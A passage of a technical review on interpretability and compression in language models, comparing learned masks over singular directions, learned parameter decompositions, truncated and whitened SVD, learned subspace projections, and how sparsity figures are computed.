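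The masked model's accuracy was almost unchanged on Gender Pronoun. On IOI it fell from 0.79 ± 0.05 to 0.70 ± 0.07, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true loss could be much smaller.

The result is weakest on Greater-Than, where exact match was only one in three. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same top answer. Many prompts have more than one correct answer, which may partly explain the low figure. After "1314 to the year 13", any number from 15 to 99 is correct, so a small shift in the probabilities can change the top answer. The masked model might still do the task well, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure. The claim that pruning 95 per cent of directions has "minimal impact" on this task therefore has little support.

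The masks agree with earlier work on where IOI happens. The name movers and backup name movers have higher average QK mask values than most other heads. Heads outside the known circuit mostly have values near zero.

### Inside head 9.6

Head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) is one of the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues looked at how each direction of its QK matrix contributes to the attention score of each token and described three directions with high mask values.

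| QK direction, by strength | Mask value | Apparent role | Typical contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | picks out the first token | far higher for the first token than for any other |
| 7th | 0.64 | separates names from actions | names +3.52 on average, actions −4.44 |
| 28th | 0.97 | picks out names | "Kevin" 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at second, "the" 0.50 |

The 28th direction has the highest mask value of the three, although 27 others in the head are stronger. The first direction seems to do the same thing whatever the task, and similar directions appear in other heads. Its mask value may be high only because QK directions get no corrupted input when the mask removes them.

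The labels are only approximate. The 28th direction gives the word "and" values between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than it gives the second "Kevin", so it doesn't respond only to names. In head 10.0, the 20th direction favours the right name in only 54 to 59 per cent of cases, against about 50 by chance. Ahmad and colleagues see this as a partial bias towards the right answer, but it is very weak.

The Greater-Than results show that a low mask value doesn't rule out a relevant function. In head 6.9, the 7th and 18th directions each score the last two digits of the starting year highest in 83.3 per cent of prompts, but their mask values are 0.000007 and 0.15. In head 9.1, the 26th direction scores the same digits highest in 90.9 per cent of prompts, yet its mask value is 0.00003, while several stronger candidates have values of 1. Once training has kept enough directions that find the year, the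 penalty favours dropping the others. The mask therefore identifies one set of directions that is nearly sufficient, and those it leaves out may include duplicates.

### The strong direction that the mask leaves out

The output direction of an OV term is a fixed vector in the residual stream. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely. Ahmad and colleagues did this for the Gender Pronoun task and compared each direction's activation, vₖ·x, on prompts that call for "he" and prompts that call for "she". In the names below, L11.H7.SV0 means the strongest direction (number 0) in head 7 of layer 11.

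| OV direction | Singular value | Tokens it promotes | Activation on "he" prompts | Activation on "she" prompts | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9.H7.SV1 | 8.87 | his, he, himself | +0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | 9.15 | her, she, herself | −0.273 | +0.652 | 1.00 |
| L11.H7.SV0 | 22.07 | herself, her, hers | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.000013 |

L11.H7.SV0 responds almost identically to both kinds of prompt, although it has by far the largest singular value and clearly feminine tokens. Its contribution, activation times singular value, is about 16.7 on "he" prompts and 17.1 on "she" prompts, a difference of 0.4. The difference for L10.H9.SV0 is 8.5, so of the two, only L10.H9.SV0 can help determine the pronoun. Selecting directions by singular value or by their tokens would still keep L11.H7.SV0.

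This is the best argument for fitting a mask to the behaviour. The same thing happens in the two-term example above, where L11.H7.SV0 still promotes feminine words on every prompt in the masked network because the corrupted run supplies almost the same activation. Setting that activation to zero would be a different experiment and might upset the balance between "he" and "she". Swapping the activations of directions with high mask values for those typical of the opposite gender can reverse the model's choice, so these directions do influence the answer.

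### Fixed axes and partial masks

The singular directions depend only on the weights, and training the mask can only turn them up or down. If a behaviour uses an input direction halfway between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both, along with whatever else they carry. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training. When two singular values are equal, the choice of directions is also arbitrary, because any rotation of the two within their shared plane gives an equally valid decomposition.

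In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find singular directions by computing the gradients of the task's loss with respect to the weights, averaging them over paraphrases of each prompt and applying SVD to the result. This requires no corrupted prompts. They use the directions to rank whole heads and MLP matrices, but don't mask the directions themselves.

The masks can also take values between 0 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as kept if its mask value exceeds 0.01, so "91.3 per cent pruned" means that 91.3 per cent of the entries are at or below that threshold. A kept direction may have a value of 0.15 or 0.53. In a QK matrix, such a value scales down the direction's effect on attention, and in an OV matrix it blends in the corrupted input. The masked network can thus use directions at strengths they never had in the original, which Csordás and colleagues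 tried to prevent by rounding their masks. A penalty on the number of nonzero entries, such as the hard-concrete penalty, would bring the values closer to 0 or 1, but Ahmad and colleagues leave that to future work.

Finally, all the results come from three short tasks in GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards.

### Learning the components themselves

If fixed axes are the problem, the axes can be learned too. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components uᵢvᵢᵀ, as SVD does, but finds the vectors by gradient descent. The vectors don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be more components than the matrix has singular directions.

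The mask depends on the input. For each component, a very small network looks at vᵢ·x and predicts a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1. Training then draws a random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the component by

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

A component with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can run at any strength from zero to full. With gᵢ = 0.2 and rᵢ = 0.5, the strength is 0.6.

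The loss has four parts. The components must add up to the original matrix, the masked network must reproduce the original output with every layer masked at once, it must also do so with one layer masked at a time, and the importances should be low. Random masking is a harder test than removing all the unimportant components together. If two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the output. Random masks will therefore show the error if both are labelled unimportant.

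The method still tests sufficiency. In the earlier toy network with two redundant units, it could rate unit a as important and unit b as unimportant, and every random mask would leave the output correct. But b alone would also produce the correct output, so "causally important" doesn't mean necessary here.

In one of Bushnaq and colleagues' toy models, the network squeezes five input features into two dimensions, so its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one per feature. SVD can find at most two directions in this matrix, so it cannot give each feature its own. Given 20 components, their new method used five, each pointing in the same direction as one column (cosine similarity 1.000), and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. It also recovered the known mechanisms of several other toy models, but the 2025 tests included no language models.

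*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to transformers. A larger team that included the original authors then applied a new version, called VPD, to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026). Besides drawing masks at random, VPD adds adversarial masks, using gradient ascent to search for the permitted mask that does the most damage.

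The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and VPD needed an average of 205 at each token position. Many components in the attention layers spread across several heads. Ahmad and colleagues could not have found these components because they decompose each head separately.

The original model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the components running and 2.94 with only the important ones, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. The result was worse in the adversarial test, where the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging mask and 25.3 after 160. The 2026 paper argues that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the model clearly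 does use some of the parts that VPD rates as unimportant, at least when the others are off in an unfavourable combination.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, question whether VPD's components have a recognisable meaning in larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 37 per cent of the time for components from GPT-2 Small, but only 20 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, on a single matrix from each model, so VPD's developers might have got better results.

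Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scored 68, 62 and 57 per cent. It learns a sparse set of activation features together with the weight components, and each feature switches one component on or off. The components only have to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that the decomposition hold up when components are removed independently, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. ASPD's components are easier to interpret, but their training gives less assurance that the network's computation really divides this way.

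On IOI, ASPD found components that match the known roles of several heads. Head 8.6, for example, helps steer later heads away from the repeated name. Removing one pair of its query and key components greatly weakened its usual attention pattern. This shows that the pattern depends on the pair, but not whether the model's answers do.

### Whether singular vectors match features

Learning the components costs much more than a single SVD, so it matters how often the fixed axes are good enough. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this for QK matrices. A feature here is a vector that stands for some concept, and a token's activation is a sum of features. The attention score between activations r and s splits into one term per singular direction:

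score(r, s) = Σ σₖ(uₖ·r)(vₖ·s)

A small model was trained to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with one attention head that should attend when the first token contains feature x₁ and the second contains feature y₁. After training, the head had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features. The same happened with 20 pairs of features at once. The features that mattered to the head also became orthogonal to one another during training, which is necessary for them all to match singular vectors.

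For the case of one pair, a theorem gives the direction exactly. The singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x₁, where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features x that the first token can contain. This vector points along x₁ when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and is tilted away from it otherwise. For example, with two features x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with x₁ and is at right angles to x₂, so the head detects the first feature without responding to the second.

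Real features are unevenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 from the features of sparse autoencoders and imposed a similar range on their small model. The average cosine similarity between features and their singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of that range. They regard this as good alignment, but a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, and a mask that kept only that singular vector would capture 56 per cent of the feature's squared length.

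For real language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true features. If singular vectors match features, then a head that attends to a token because of a few features should get its score from a few singular directions. Franco and colleagues tested this on IOI prompts in GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, which has public snapshots from throughout its training. In Pythia, one to four directions were typically enough to account for the attention in the heads they examined, and the number fell as training went on. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the scores were no longer concentrated in a few directions, so a few large singular values don't explain the result on their own. The largest contributions often came from directions with the smallest singular values, which fits the high mask value of the 28th direction in head 9.6.

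The count of one to four makes the result look somewhat sparser than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total and can leave out large negative terms. Some heads also showed little concentration, perhaps because they respond to many features. A head that responds to more features than it has dimensions can't give each its own singular vector, and in the small model the surplus features shared vectors.

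*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) already relies on the match. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, projects each onto the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix, and treats the pieces as candidate signals between components. The evidence supports this use better than it supports the full mask of Ahmad and colleagues, because the evidence concerns only QK matrices. These account for about a quarter of the directions in that mask, and the rest are in OV and MLP matrices.

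## Truncated SVD as a baseline, and learned subspaces compared with it

Truncated SVD, which keeps the k strongest singular directions of each matrix, is the obvious baseline for a learned mask over singular directions because, unlike the mask, it needs no prompts or training. But it is a weak baseline, because in a large language model it can reduce the output to near-random guessing at sizes where better methods do only modest damage. Outperforming it may therefore be little evidence that a learned mask is good.

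### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. To measure how far an approximation W′ is from W, take the differences between their entries, square them, add the squares and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, written ‖W − W′‖. In 1936 Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved that for every W′ of rank k or less,

‖W − W′‖² ≥ σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

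and that truncated SVD reaches this minimum. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, describes the theorem as the justification for SVD-based compression in general.

For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), dropping the weaker term leaves errors of 1.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 5, the square of the dropped singular value, and no rank-one matrix has a smaller sum of squared errors.

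The guarantee covers the error in one matrix on its own. It extends to the matrix's output if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction, and to the network's behaviour if every output also matters equally. Neither condition holds for a layer inside a trained network. Inputs are much larger in some directions than in others, and later layers use only some of the outputs, but truncation takes neither fact into account.

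### A strong direction that the next layer ignores

The matrix W = diag(10, 1) turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (10x₁, x₂). Suppose the next layer uses only the second coordinate, so the network's output depends on x₂ alone.

Truncating to one direction keeps the one with singular value 10. The error in the matrix is then 1, but the next layer receives 0 for every input. Keeping the other direction would give an error of 10 but would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

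Taking the size of the inputs into account fixes this only if x₁ is typically less than a tenth of the size of x₂. If x₁ is typically 0.01 and x₂ is typically 1, the two directions contribute about 0.1 and 1 to the layer's output, and a method that compares these contributions keeps x₂. If both inputs are typically 1, the contributions are 10 and 1, and the method keeps x₁ again. A real example is L11.H7.SV0, the strong feminine direction in the Gender Pronoun task, which the input activates strongly but which does little to decide the answer.

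### Whitening the inputs

Real inputs are also correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are both large but always nearly equal, the input has almost no component along the direction that measures x₁ − x₂. An earlier method called ASVD scales each coordinate separately, so it doesn't account for these correlations.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, handle the correlations by whitening, which means transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. They collect a layer's inputs on some sample text as the columns of a matrix X and aim to minimise the error in the layer's output, ‖WX − W′X‖. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) has a short derivation of the solution:

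1. Find a matrix S for which SSᵀ = XXᵀ. A standard procedure, the Cholesky decomposition, does this.
2. The transformed inputs S⁻¹X are then white, so by the same argument as above they drop out of the error: ‖WX − W′X‖ = ‖(WS − W′S)S⁻¹X‖ = ‖WS − W′S‖.
3. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice for W′S is the truncated SVD of WS. Multiplying the result by S⁻¹ gives W′.

Dropping a single term now causes an output error exactly equal to its singular value. ASVD does not guarantee this. In one example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, dropping the smallest singular value, 0.1, caused an error of 1.1, while dropping 0.9 would have caused an error of 0.7.

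Whitening completely solves the input half of the problem, but it still measures error at the layer's own output. It therefore keeps the wrong direction of diag(10, 1) whenever x₁ is large enough.

### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, bring in the later layers through the loss. They estimate the importance of each weight by squaring the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and averaging over the training examples. This average is an estimate of the Fisher information. Ideally, W′ would minimise

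Σ Fᵢⱼ(Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)²

where Fᵢⱼ is the importance of weight Wᵢⱼ. In general this problem has no closed-form solution. Hsu and colleagues therefore give all the weights that leave the same input coordinate a shared importance, the sum of their individual ones. An ordinary SVD of the rescaled matrix then solves the problem.

The simplification loses the information needed for diag(10, 1). The weight from x₁ to the second output is 0, but changing it would change the network's answer, so its slope is large. If the two inputs are equally large, x₁ therefore looks as important as x₂. The table assumes that the slope of the loss at the second output has the same typical size for all inputs.

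| Method | x₁ typically 0.01, x₂ typically 1 | Both typically 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | keeps x₁ | keeps x₁ |
| Weighting by input size | keeps x₂ | keeps x₁ |
| Fisher, one importance per input | keeps x₂ | keeps x₁ |
| Fisher, one importance per weight | keeps x₂ | keeps x₂ |

*Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) treats these methods as one family. Plain SVD factors the matrix as it is, the method of Hsu and colleagues first rescales one side, and the general version first applies a full transformation to both sides. Transforming the output side lets the method give less weight to outputs that later layers don't use.

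Another weakness of all Fisher weights is that they describe how the loss responds to small changes in the network's parameters, and removing most of a matrix's directions is a large change.

### How much the choice of directions matters

Compression papers report the share of parameters removed from a model. Storing a d × d matrix at rank r takes 2dr numbers, so removing 20 per cent of the parameters leaves 40 per cent of the directions, and removing 70 per cent leaves 15 per cent.

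Their usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A model that guesses uniformly among N tokens has a perplexity of N, so uniform guessing over LLaMA-7B's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B by 20 per cent and measured its perplexity on two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4.

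| Method | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 7.34 |
| Plain truncation | 20,061 | 18,800 |
| Fisher weighting (Hsu and colleagues) | 1,727 | 1,511 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 15.93 |
| Whitening (SVD-LLM) | 7.94 | 15.84 |

Plain truncation did little better than random guessing. ASVD and SVD-LLM, which both take the inputs into account, kept the model usable. The advantage of SVD-LLM's whitening over ASVD almost disappeared on C4, probably because the sample text for whitening came from WikiText-2. At 40 per cent compression, SVD-LLM's perplexity on C4 was 50 and ASVD's was 1,109, though at that level SVD-LLM also adjusts the remaining weights.

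Plain truncation harms smaller models much more than larger ones. At 20 per cent compression, the WikiText-2 perplexity was 946 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 54 for the 30-billion one and 11.27 for the 65-billion one. A learned part can therefore look far better than truncated SVD in a small model but only slightly better in a large one.

Kalvakolanu tested whether truncation does harm simply by weakening each layer's output, by cutting GPT-2's attention matrices to an eighth of their rank and measuring how many directions the token vectors in one layer effectively spread over. Truncation reduced this number from 3.16 to 2.93. Shrinking the value and output matrices by a matching amount, without removing any directions, reduced it only to 3.12, so about 83 per cent of the effect came from which subspace survived. The test used a few sentences and didn't measure task performance, but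 it supports treating the choice of subspace as the main issue.

Fine-tuning after truncation can hide a poor choice of directions. Hsu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on MNLI, a task with three possible answers that tests whether one sentence follows from another. They then kept 33 per cent of the rank in each layer. Accuracy fell from 84.7 per cent to 35.6 with plain truncation and to 52.8 with Fisher weighting. After further fine-tuning, the two versions scored 82.8 and 83.0. A comparison meant to show which directions carry a behaviour must therefore keep the remaining weights frozen.

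### Learning which subspace to remove

Bini, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression*, train the choice of subspace with a method called Learnable Subspace Projections (LSP). LSP leaves the network's weights frozen, as a learned mask does, but it can remove any direction, while a mask over singular directions can remove only those.

To remove k input directions from a matrix W, LSP uses a matrix U whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The projector

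P = I − UUᵀ

subtracts from an input its component along each of these columns and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. The layer then uses WP in place of W.

Gradient descent would not normally keep the columns of U perpendicular. LSP therefore trains an unconstrained matrix V of the same shape and computes U from it in every forward pass by QR decomposition. This procedure takes the columns of V in turn, subtracts from each its components along the columns before it, and scales the remainder to length one. Any other set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace would give the same P, so only the subspace matters. Because a subspace can vary continuously, LSP doesn't need the rounding or straight-through estimators used for binary masks.

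In the diag(10, 1) example, V is a single column, and QR decomposition just scales it to length one. Suppose it starts at (3, 4), so that U = (0.6, 0.8). Then

P = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

WP = [6.4, −4.8; −0.48, 0.36]

with a semicolon between the rows. The next layer should receive x₂ but receives −0.48x₁ + 0.36x₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated with an average square of 1, the mean squared error is 0.64, which is the square of U's second entry. One gradient step with a learning rate of 10 moves V to about (4.54, 2.85) and reduces the error to 0.28. Further steps turn U towards (1, 0), which removes x₁ and keeps x₂. The loss supplies the information about the next layer that truncation lacks, and the size of x₁ no longer decides the outcome.

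For a language model, the loss is the KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions in the training text. Bini and colleagues used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They trained the projectors of all layers together, so each could adjust to the errors the others caused. Layers with the same input activations, such as a block's query, key and value matrices, share one projector. A projector can also act on a layer's output, as PW, when the output has fewer dimensions than the input.

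To make training more stable, the projectors take effect gradually over the first pass through the data, and some of the directions marked for removal are randomly kept for a time. The finished model uses neither technique and removes every marked direction completely, unlike Ahmad and colleagues' masks.

### The starting point and the ranks

LSP starts from whitened truncation. On the output side, whitened truncation already amounts to multiplying W by an orthogonal projector, so it needs no change. On the input side, whitening stretches the space, so the subspace that truncation keeps isn't perpendicular to the one it removes. Bini and colleagues keep the same subspace but remove its orthogonal complement instead. They prove that this adds some error unless the two original subspaces were already perpendicular.

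The next decision is how many directions to remove from each layer. Whitening ranks directions within one matrix but cannot rank them across matrices, because an error of the same size may matter more in one layer than in another. Other methods, including *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), also give different matrices different ranks.

Bini and colleagues directly measure the effect of truncating one layer, or one group that shares a projector, by recording the KL divergence at the model's output while the rest of the network stays intact. For Llama-2-7B they do this at 15 levels of removal. Starting from the full model, the program then repeatedly takes the step that adds the least KL divergence per parameter saved. For example, it would choose a step that adds 0.03 and saves ten million parameters over one that adds 0.01 and saves two million.

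Measuring each truncation separately misses how they interact, as does testing GPT-2 Small's MLP layers one at a time. In Llama-2-7B, the divergence with all the truncations in place was 2.1 to 4.3 times the sum of the divergences from each truncation alone. Joint training has to compensate for the extra divergence.

The resulting ranks are very uneven. At 70 per cent compression, the groups of query, key and value matrices keep only about a seventh of their full rank, much less than the MLP matrices. Later blocks keep more than earlier ones. At 30 per cent compression, 53 of the 128 layers and groups keep their full rank. In OPT-1.3B, a smaller model, allocating ranks by measurement lowered perplexity after training by 0.2 to 0.9 compared with the best alternative rule, so most of LSP's gain must come from something other than rank allocation.

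### Llama-2-7B with and without learning

The original Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 on WikiText-2. Bini and colleagues compared LSP with an untrained version of itself and with SVD-LLM, at three levels of compression.

| Method | What training changes | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM, whitening only | nothing | 10.4 | 30.2 | 214.9 |
| LSP before training | nothing | 9.4 | 29.8 | 222.8 |
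| SVD-LLM with fine-tuning | the weights | 6.5 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| LSP | the subspaces | 6.6 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

SVD-LLM with fine-tuning was the strongest baseline at 70 per cent. The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which adds a small low-rank update to each matrix. The comparison of 10.9 with 13.3 is therefore between two kinds of training. It can help an engineer choose a compression method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of subspace.

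Untrained LSP is the fair control for that purpose because it has the same weights, the same rank in every layer, and the same shared projectors and starting subspaces as the trained version. The two differ only in whether the subspaces are trained, and training reduces perplexity from 222.8 to 10.9. The trained result varied by only about 0.1 across three random seeds.

However, the control isn't the best result possible without training. The measured ranks suit the trained model, and whitened truncation with uniform ranks reached 172. SliceGPT, which removes directions according to the size of the activations, reached 86.3, and the improvement is large even from there.

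It's harder to say what the projectors learned. In a group that keeps a seventh of its 4,096 input directions, V has about 14 million adjustable entries, so training could easily adapt the model as well as find the directions it already used. The same doubt applies to learned masks. A variant of LSP trained on next-token prediction shows that adaptation can happen, because it lowered the test perplexity of OPT-125M from 27.9 to 24.5 with 30 per cent of the parameters removed. Merely preserving the original model couldn't produce that gain, which Bini and colleagues attribute to specialisation on WikiText. The KL version's training objective doesn't reward outperforming the original. But one layer's projector may still learn to compensate for damage caused by another's, and the subspaces would then work well together without being the ones the full network relied on.

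The result of training also depends on the starting point. Bini and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset from two starting points. At 70 per cent compression, the final perplexity was 37.9 when training started from whitened truncation and 49.8 when it started from truncation by the size of the activations alone. Training evidently settled on different subspaces, and the better one may not be the best available.

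The part that LSP keeps is also not sufficient for everything the model does. At 70 per cent compression, average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks was 42.2 per cent, well above SVD-LLM's 36.0 but far below the original model's 56.9. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50 per cent, accuracy fell from 69.9 to 51.7 per cent.

### Removal across the spectrum

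If singular values were a good guide to which directions matter, a trained projector P would keep the strong directions of each matrix and remove the weak ones. To check, Bini and colleagues took each singular vector wᵢ of the original matrix and computed aᵢ, the length of Pwᵢ, which is 1 if the projector leaves the direction untouched and 0 if it removes it. The loss of strength is σᵢ(1 − aᵢ), where σᵢ is the singular value for wᵢ.

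In Llama-2-7B, removal extended across the whole spectrum with no sharp cut-off. In the query, key and value matrices, it was greatest for the strongest directions. This measure favours strong directions, since a direction with a strength of 10 that loses a tenth of it counts for more than one with a strength of 0.5 that disappears. Even so, truncated SVD would leave the strong directions unchanged.

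Learning contributed little to this pattern. The untrained projectors already removed strength across the whole spectrum, and training changed the amounts by a median of 1 per cent. But in 244 of 248 compressed layers and groups, training removed more from the strongest quarter of the directions and kept more of the weakest half. Bini and colleagues conclude that whitened truncation discards weak directions that the output depends on, and that learning corrects this.

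But such a small shift can hardly account for a twentyfold fall in perplexity. More likely, the important changes don't appear in this measure. Two projectors can shorten each singular direction by the same amount as each other and still keep very different information. In two dimensions, for example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) or the direction (0.6, −0.8) shortens the first axis to 0.8 and the second to 0.6, so the measure is the same for both. Yet the directions that survive, (0.8, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), are 74 degrees apart.

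### Whether the leading directions carry the task

Other researchers have found that the strongest directions are the ones that matter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, report that the leading singular vectors of a pretrained model barely change during fine-tuning. They also removed singular directions from full weight matrices. Performance dropped at once when they removed the strongest first, but when they started with the weakest, they could remove more than 90 per cent of the directions in some tasks with negligible effect.

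The weak directions together held a substantial share of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. In the last block of several image models, the 30 strongest directions held only 10 to 15 per cent of it, and reaching 90 per cent took about 60 per cent of the directions. Dropping 90 per cent of the directions would therefore be a very poor approximation by the matrix error used in the Eckart–Young theorem, yet it did no harm in some tasks. This is further evidence that matrix error is a poor measure of behaviour, though here truncation does better than its matrix error suggests.

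Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, seem to find the opposite. They dropped weak singular directions after CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, had been fine-tuned on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy fell on ImageNet and on five collections of differently distributed images, even when the remaining directions held 95 per cent of the squared norm.

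The two papers truncate different matrices, however. Yu, Wang and colleagues truncate the full weights. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues truncate the fine-tuning update, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, and add what is left back to the pretrained weights. Their truncation therefore removes part of what fine-tuning changed, but no direction of the pretrained weights.

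Suppose the pretrained matrix is diag(10, 1) and fine-tuning adds diag(0.1, 0.5), giving diag(10.1, 1.5). Truncating the fine-tuned matrix to its strongest direction gives diag(10.1, 0). Truncating only the update to its strongest direction and adding it back to the pretrained matrix gives diag(10, 1.5). The results differ because the update's strongest direction is the weakest direction of the weights. In real models the very strongest directions of the two often line up, but Yu, Wang and colleagues found that by the hundredth direction their cosine similarity was always below 0.1. Opposite claims about whether weak directions matter can therefore both be true if one is about the weak directions of the weights and the other is about those of the update.

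This removes the direct contradiction between the two papers but doesn't settle the wider dispute, partly because the number of directions needed depends on the task, even for the same kind of matrix. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues truncated the updates for 20 smaller image-classification tasks, 5 per cent of the directions were enough to match the fine-tuned models' average accuracy. Fine-tuning on ImageNet apparently spreads its changes over many more directions.

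Weak directions can matter in full weights too. Hsu and colleagues divided the singular directions of a fine-tuned BERT into ten groups by strength and removed one group at a time from all layers. On a sentence-similarity test, losing the weakest tenth did as much damage as losing the second-strongest tenth. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found that removing the strongest directions always raised perplexity by a large amount. But in the matrices leading into and out of the MLP layers, the weakest tenth mattered more than the tenths in the middle. A cut-off at any k would discard the weakest directions first and keep less important ones from the middle.

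These results are harder to reconcile with the finding that 90 per cent of the weak directions are dispensable. Hsu and colleagues' plain truncation removed only 67 per cent, yet it brought BERT close to guessing on MNLI. The number of layers truncated may explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues truncated every layer, so errors could build up, but Yu, Wang and colleagues don't state how many layers they truncated at once.

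A direction with a small singular value can still matter if its inputs are large. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that some of the weakest singular vectors overlap with the directions in which the activations vary most. Whitening would rank such a direction higher than plain SVD does. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment on the matrix that produces the logits. Removing the residual stream's component along the weakest 5 per cent of that matrix's input directions raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size.

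## Measuring how small the part is and how well behaviour is preserved

The claim that 5 per cent of a network preserves a behaviour depends on how the researcher measures the part's size and how well it preserves the behaviour. Changing either measurement can change the claim, even if the part stays the same. The percentage depends on what the researcher counts and what total they divide it by. Whether the behaviour survives depends on how they compare the outputs and which prompts they use.

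### Weights, connections, directions and rank

A part of a weight matrix can be tiny when measured by its number of nonzero weights but as large as possible when measured by its number of singular directions with nonzero strength, or the reverse. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights and at most 768 such directions. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere uses 0.13 per cent of the weights but all 768 directions. If every entry is one, the matrix uses all the weights but only one direction, which is 0.13 per cent of the maximum.

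The share of directions kept also differs from the share of stored numbers kept. For example, dropping a fifth of the 768 directions in one of GPT-2 Small's MLP matrices saves almost no storage. Counting connections gives yet another measure, because a connection counts as kept if any of its weights are kept.

Rank counts weak singular directions as fully as strong ones, and a trained matrix often has many weak ones whose strength never reaches zero. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, therefore track the effective rank:

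ER(W) = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. The earlier matrix with singular values of 6.71 and 2.24 has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its effective rank is 1.75. Like the matrix error in the Eckart–Young theorem, effective rank depends only on the matrix, not on how the network uses it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures size in connections so that different kinds of parts can be compared. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, and keeping a quarter of the numbers in its output counts as keeping a quarter of those connections. For a head with 200 outgoing connections, keeping 192 of its 768 output numbers counts as keeping 50 connections. A whole component therefore counts as many connections, which is probably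 why methods that select whole components scored poorly on the benchmark. The conversion doesn't cover single weights or singular directions.

### Two sparsity figures for one mask

Even with a single unit, the total is a choice. Ahmad and colleagues, who learned a mask over singular directions, report that their IOI mask has a sparsity of 91.32 per cent and also of 98.66 per cent. The formulas are

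relative sparsity = 1 − n / N(learnable)

full sparsity = 1 − n / N(total)

Here n is the number of directions the mask keeps. Only the 37,020 directions with nonzero singular values are learnable, so n is about 3,213.

The total also includes directions whose singular value is zero. Adding up 144 QK matrices with 769 directions each, 144 OV matrices with 768, and 12 MLP layers with 769 + 768 gives 239,772. Then 1 − 3,213/239,772 is 98.66 per cent, as reported. (The paper describes the total as covering only the OV matrices, but the published figures fit only if it covers all of them.)

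The full sparsity figure overstates what the mask achieved. A mask that kept every learnable direction would leave the network unchanged and still have a full sparsity of 84.6 per cent. Its relative sparsity would be zero, so the relative figure is the one to compare with other learned masks.

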